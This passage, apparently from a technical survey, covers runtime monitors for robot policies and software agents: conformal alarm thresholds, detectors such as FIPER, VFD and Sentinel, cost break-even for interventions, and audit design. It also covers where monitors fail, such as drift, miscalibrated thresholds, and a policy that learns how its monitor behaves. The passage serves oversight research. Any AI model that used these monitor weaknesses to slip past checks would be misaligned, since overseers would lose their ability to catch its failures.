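The overseer collects n successful attempts that played no part in training the critic, and records the critic's lowest output during each. The threshold is the k-th lowest of these numbers, and an alarm sounds when the critic's output falls below it. If a new successful attempt comes from the same distribution, its lowest output is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. It therefore causes a false alarm with probability

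k / (n + 1)

A 5% limit on false alarms allows k = 10 with 199 successes, but only k = 1 with 19. Ten successes are too few for a 5% limit, because using even the lowest of their ten numbers gives a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9%. Several of the robot experiments below used only ten successes for calibration.

The proof does not depend on the critic's accuracy, so a critic that outputs random numbers would also meet the 5% limit, while missing about 95% of failures. To limit misses, the overseer can run the same procedure on failed attempts. With 19 failures, the overseer can take the critic's lowest output in each and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 values. This catches the next failure with 95% probability, but it may also flag any number of successes. Robot developers often have few failures to calibrate on, whereas a developer who has trained a language model with PPO usually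 has thousands.

The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks. A 5% false-alarm rate could mean 1% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) make this point about their own method. They propose an "autonomy contract", under which a system acts alone but must alert its user when the chance of reaching the user's target falls below an agreed level, such as 0.99.

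Their method corrects a predicted distribution of total reward. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the total will fall below the target. For each of 99 calibration attempts, the model had also predicted a level that the total had a 10% chance of falling below. If 24 of those attempts ended below their predicted levels, the corrected probability is about 24.5%. This would help with critics whose returns include penalties, because it gives the chance of reaching a chosen total instead of a hard-to-interpret average.

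All these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration attempts and the new one is equally likely. Suppose a robot moves to a darker room, where the critic's outputs are 0.1 lower throughout every attempt. If the lowest output used to be within 0.1 above the threshold in 30% of successes, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 35%. If the outputs rise instead, false alarms become rarer and the monitor misses more failures, which is harder to notice. Updating the policy can break the guarantee in the same way.

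Alarm thresholds set on old data can miss their intended false-alarm rate on new data. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds on validation data to give robot monitors a false-alarm rate of 5%. On new attempts, a monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had a false-alarm rate of about 7%. A detector that used the policy's hidden states averaged 26.5% on tasks held out of its training.

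### How robot monitors look for trouble

Monitoring policies as they run is most developed in robotics. Many robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, so they have no reward and no critic. Engineers are also reluctant to collect failures that could break the robot. They therefore often use monitors that look for signs of trouble and need only successful attempts for calibration.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which combines two warning signs, unfamiliar input and widely varying movement plans. To detect unfamiliar input, FIPER trains a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on camera views from successful attempts. The small network copies poorly on views unlike those, so its error serves as the first score. For the second score, FIPER samples many movement plans from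 the policy and measures how much they differ. It sums each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Across five tasks, this method had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The results depended heavily on the alarm rule. The last column applies each rule's rates to the opening example, where 5% of tasks fail.

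| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs are high | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 65% | 12% |
| Both signs are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 19% |
| Either sign is high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 8% |

The first rule had the best overall score, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee covers the second rule, which flagged 16% of successes even though its nominal limits ranged from 1% to 10%. The tests included altered objects and positions, which probably explains much of the excess.

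A robot can often handle an unfamiliar scene, so a monitor that reacts to novelty alone will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the unfamiliar scenes a policy can handle from those it can't. Their policies produce a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. The team fine-tuned two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and measured how much the copies' adjustments differed, a score they call velocity-field disagreement (VFD). Monitoring with VFD correctly raised no alarm in 81% of the unfamiliar situations that the policy handled, compared with 58% and 54% for two novelty detectors.

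VFD's balanced accuracy was 72%, 8 percentage points above the best alternative. If both figures describe the same trials, VFD caught only about 63% of failures. The comparison tested FIPER's two warning signs separately but not together, although the combination had worked best. On a real robot, using two copies made each decision take 1.53 times as long. Four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but took 2.48 times as long. Adding random noise to one copy's weights, which avoids training a second, took 1.17 times as long and gave a balanced accuracy of 68%.

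A policy can also fail while its actions look confident and consistent. Sentinel, which Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore pairs two detectors. The first detects erratic behaviour. The robot replans before finishing its previous plan, so consecutive plans overlap, and the detector adds up how much they differ where they overlap. The second is a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress.

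In tests where the robot mostly got stuck or drifted off course, the consistency detector caught 44% of failures. Adding a vision-language model raised this to 93% but increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. In a real chair-pushing task, the two together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, so it is much better suited to detecting a stalled robot than an imminent collision.

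Scores that build up over a whole attempt can look better at detecting failures than they are. *FIPER* found that such scores work largely because failed attempts last longer. In *RESCUE*, all 262 failures ran until the time limit, so counting steps was enough to separate them perfectly from successes. A monitor that counted steps since the last progress had an AUC of 0.979 over whole attempts, but 0.637 when limited to the early part.

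### Robot detectors closer to a critic

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) monitors a robot with a learned Q-function that estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal, and defines risk as 1 minus that estimate. The robot calls a human when the situation is new, or when it is familiar but risky, such as a step with little room for error. A novelty detector alone would miss the second case. However, discounting makes states further from the goal look riskier, even when the robot will succeed.

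*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the policy's internal features, using only a success or failure label for each attempt. A critic's training data is similar, but the detector is separate and isn't used to train the policy. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures without failure data by combining evidence of unusual internal features and inconsistent plans.

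The comparisons for FIPER, VFD, Sentinel and *RESCUE* included no reinforcement-learning critic, so they can't show whether one would do better. The nearest evidence comes from the hidden-state detector in *RESCUE*, which followed SAFE's design. It ranked failures well, but its threshold transferred badly to new tasks.

### When an alarm makes things worse

Ahmedt-Aristizabal's team also tested whether acting on robot alarms helped. They saved the simulator's state throughout each attempt and restarted from the saved points 128,340 times. After each restart, they either let the policy continue or first ran a short recovery script that released the object and backed the arm away.

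One policy failed 66 times on altered versions of the training tasks. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of those attempts contained a saved point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it continued. With the recovery script, that number rose to 33. But the script made recovery less likely for deliberately weakened versions of the policy, so a response that helps one policy can harm another.

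The team then calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting the robot would pay. If p is the failure rate, S the average saving per failure (with missed failures counted as zero) and F the cost of a false alarm, the break-even rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × S / F

They valued a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset. For the monitor that counted steps since the last progress, p was 0.137, S was 0.079 and F was 1.24, which gives a break-even rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure immediately would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. In the two main settings, no real monitor did clearly better than never intervening, whether its alarms triggered a reset or the recovery script.

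These figures depend heavily on the costs. A failure in the simulator wastes time but breaks nothing, so stopping it early saves little. In the example with $5 checks and $100 failures, the same formula gives a break-even rate of 63%, so the monitor could flag 600 of the 950 successes before the checks cost more than they saved. When checks are cheap and failures are expensive, a monitor can therefore be far less accurate than the robot results suggest and still be worth using, provided the person checking can fix the problem. That isn't always possible. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes work by Soddy and colleagues that predicted a robot policy's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tested reliably raised its success rate.

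### Confidence from past cases

Agents that use websites and command lines pose a similar problem, since one wrong click or deleted file can ruin a task. Before the agent takes a proposed action, the critic in *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether that action will advance the task. The critic is an ordinary language model with fixed weights. It judges the next step rather than the chance of finishing the whole task, so it isn't a value function.

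After each task, a language model reviews the record and labels every step productive or unproductive by majority vote over five passes. The system stores each step with its label and the critic's original confidence. When the agent proposes a new action, the critic receives the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones. For example, it may receive a similar click to which it gave a confidence of 0.9 but which was later labeled unproductive.

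This method had the best or equal-best calibration error, Brier score and AUC in all twelve combinations of four benchmarks and three language models. With GPT-5.4 on the web benchmark Mind2Web, removing the stored cases raised the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.318. Keeping only the productive cases raised it to 0.241, so the unproductive cases also helped calibration.

The practical gains were smaller. In one test on Mind2Web, 19.4% of steps were correct. Among the half with the highest confidence, 28.8% were correct, compared with 23.4% for a critic that reasoned about each step without stored cases. At that overall success rate, always forecasting 19.4% would give a Brier score of 0.156, which is better (lower) than the best of the method's three Mind2Web scores, 0.169. The method's probabilities may therefore be no better than a constant forecast, even though its ranking of steps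 is useful.

In a simulation where a perfect reviewer corrected the three steps with the lowest confidence in each task, success rose from 2.1% to 23.7%. Choosing the steps by plain stated confidence raised it to 22.8%, and choosing them with knowledge of the correct answers raised it to 34.9%.

The method needs no human labels, but in these experiments the same language model acted as the agent, acted as the critic and assigned the labels. If that model wrongly labels a step as productive, the stored label can confirm the mistake. Replacing its labels with true ones lowered the calibration error only slightly on Mind2Web, from 0.176 to 0.169, but the reduction was larger on a benchmark of phone tasks.

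### Critics that disagree

Disagreement between critics could also serve as an alarm, but critics for language models may be too alike for this to work. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that two critics behaved almost identically when they started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. Their method, AsyPPO, trains each critic on a different half of the attempts at every question, so the critics differ noticeably but both still learn about every question. Two small critics, with 1.7 billion parameters each, successfully guided a policy with 14 billion, and the method used about 20% less peak memory than standard PPO.

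AsyPPO uses disagreement among its critics to adjust training. It skips the policy update where the critics agree most, on the assumption that little is left to learn there, and stops encouraging exploration where they disagree most. These changes improved training, but the experiments didn't test whether disagreement predicts failed attempts or wrong forecasts. VFD provides better evidence for using disagreement as an alarm, although it compares copies of the policy rather than critics.

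### Choosing a monitor design

The choice of design depends on which kind of failure the overseer most wants to prevent.

| Choice | Failures it addresses | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the training critic | Policies with no forecast at all | Discounting, penalties, errors learned in training | Running up to a second model as large as the policy |
| Train a separate monitor on outcomes | Forecasts distorted by discounting and penalties | The verifier's mistakes, and blind spots from shared data | Outcome labels and extra training |
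| Keep the monitor out of training and selection | Behaviour that training reinforces because the monitor overrates it | A policy that works out how the monitor behaves | Giving up the score as a reward or a way to choose answers |
| Combine monitors with different data or signals | Mistakes that only one monitor makes | Mistakes they share | More computation, and more false alarms if any one can sound the alarm |
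| Audit against true outcomes | Drift, new tasks and wrong thresholds | Rare failures that the sample misses | People's time |

The training critic is a reasonable first monitor if the reward is simply success or failure and the critic served only as a baseline. If the reward includes other terms, a separate output adds little compute when it can share the policy's hidden states. A separate network takes more compute and helps most if it learns from different attempts.

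Keeping a monitor out of training requires care after deployment. If the overseer saves only the jobs the monitor approved, and the developer later trains the next policy on them, the monitor's approval becomes part of the training signal. Saving a random sample of all jobs avoids this, but some of those jobs will be bad examples to train on.

Audits have to include jobs that raised no alarm. An overseer who checks only the 135 alarms in the opening example learns that 40 are real, but not that the monitor missed 10 other failures. Checking 100 of the 865 unflagged jobs at random would find 1.2 of those failures on average, with a 29% chance of finding none. At $5 a check, this would add $500 to the $675 spent on alarms. If the audit finds too many missed failures, the overseer can send more jobs to people until someone repairs the monitor, much as SCALE's reliability weight reduces a critic's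 influence when its forecasts are poor.

If the critic ranks jobs well, sampling more heavily just above the alarm threshold will find more misses for the same money. Some checks should still go to jobs with very high forecasts, because only those checks can reveal confident mistakes like KataGo's. The auditors also need to judge success without relying on the verifier used to train the critic.
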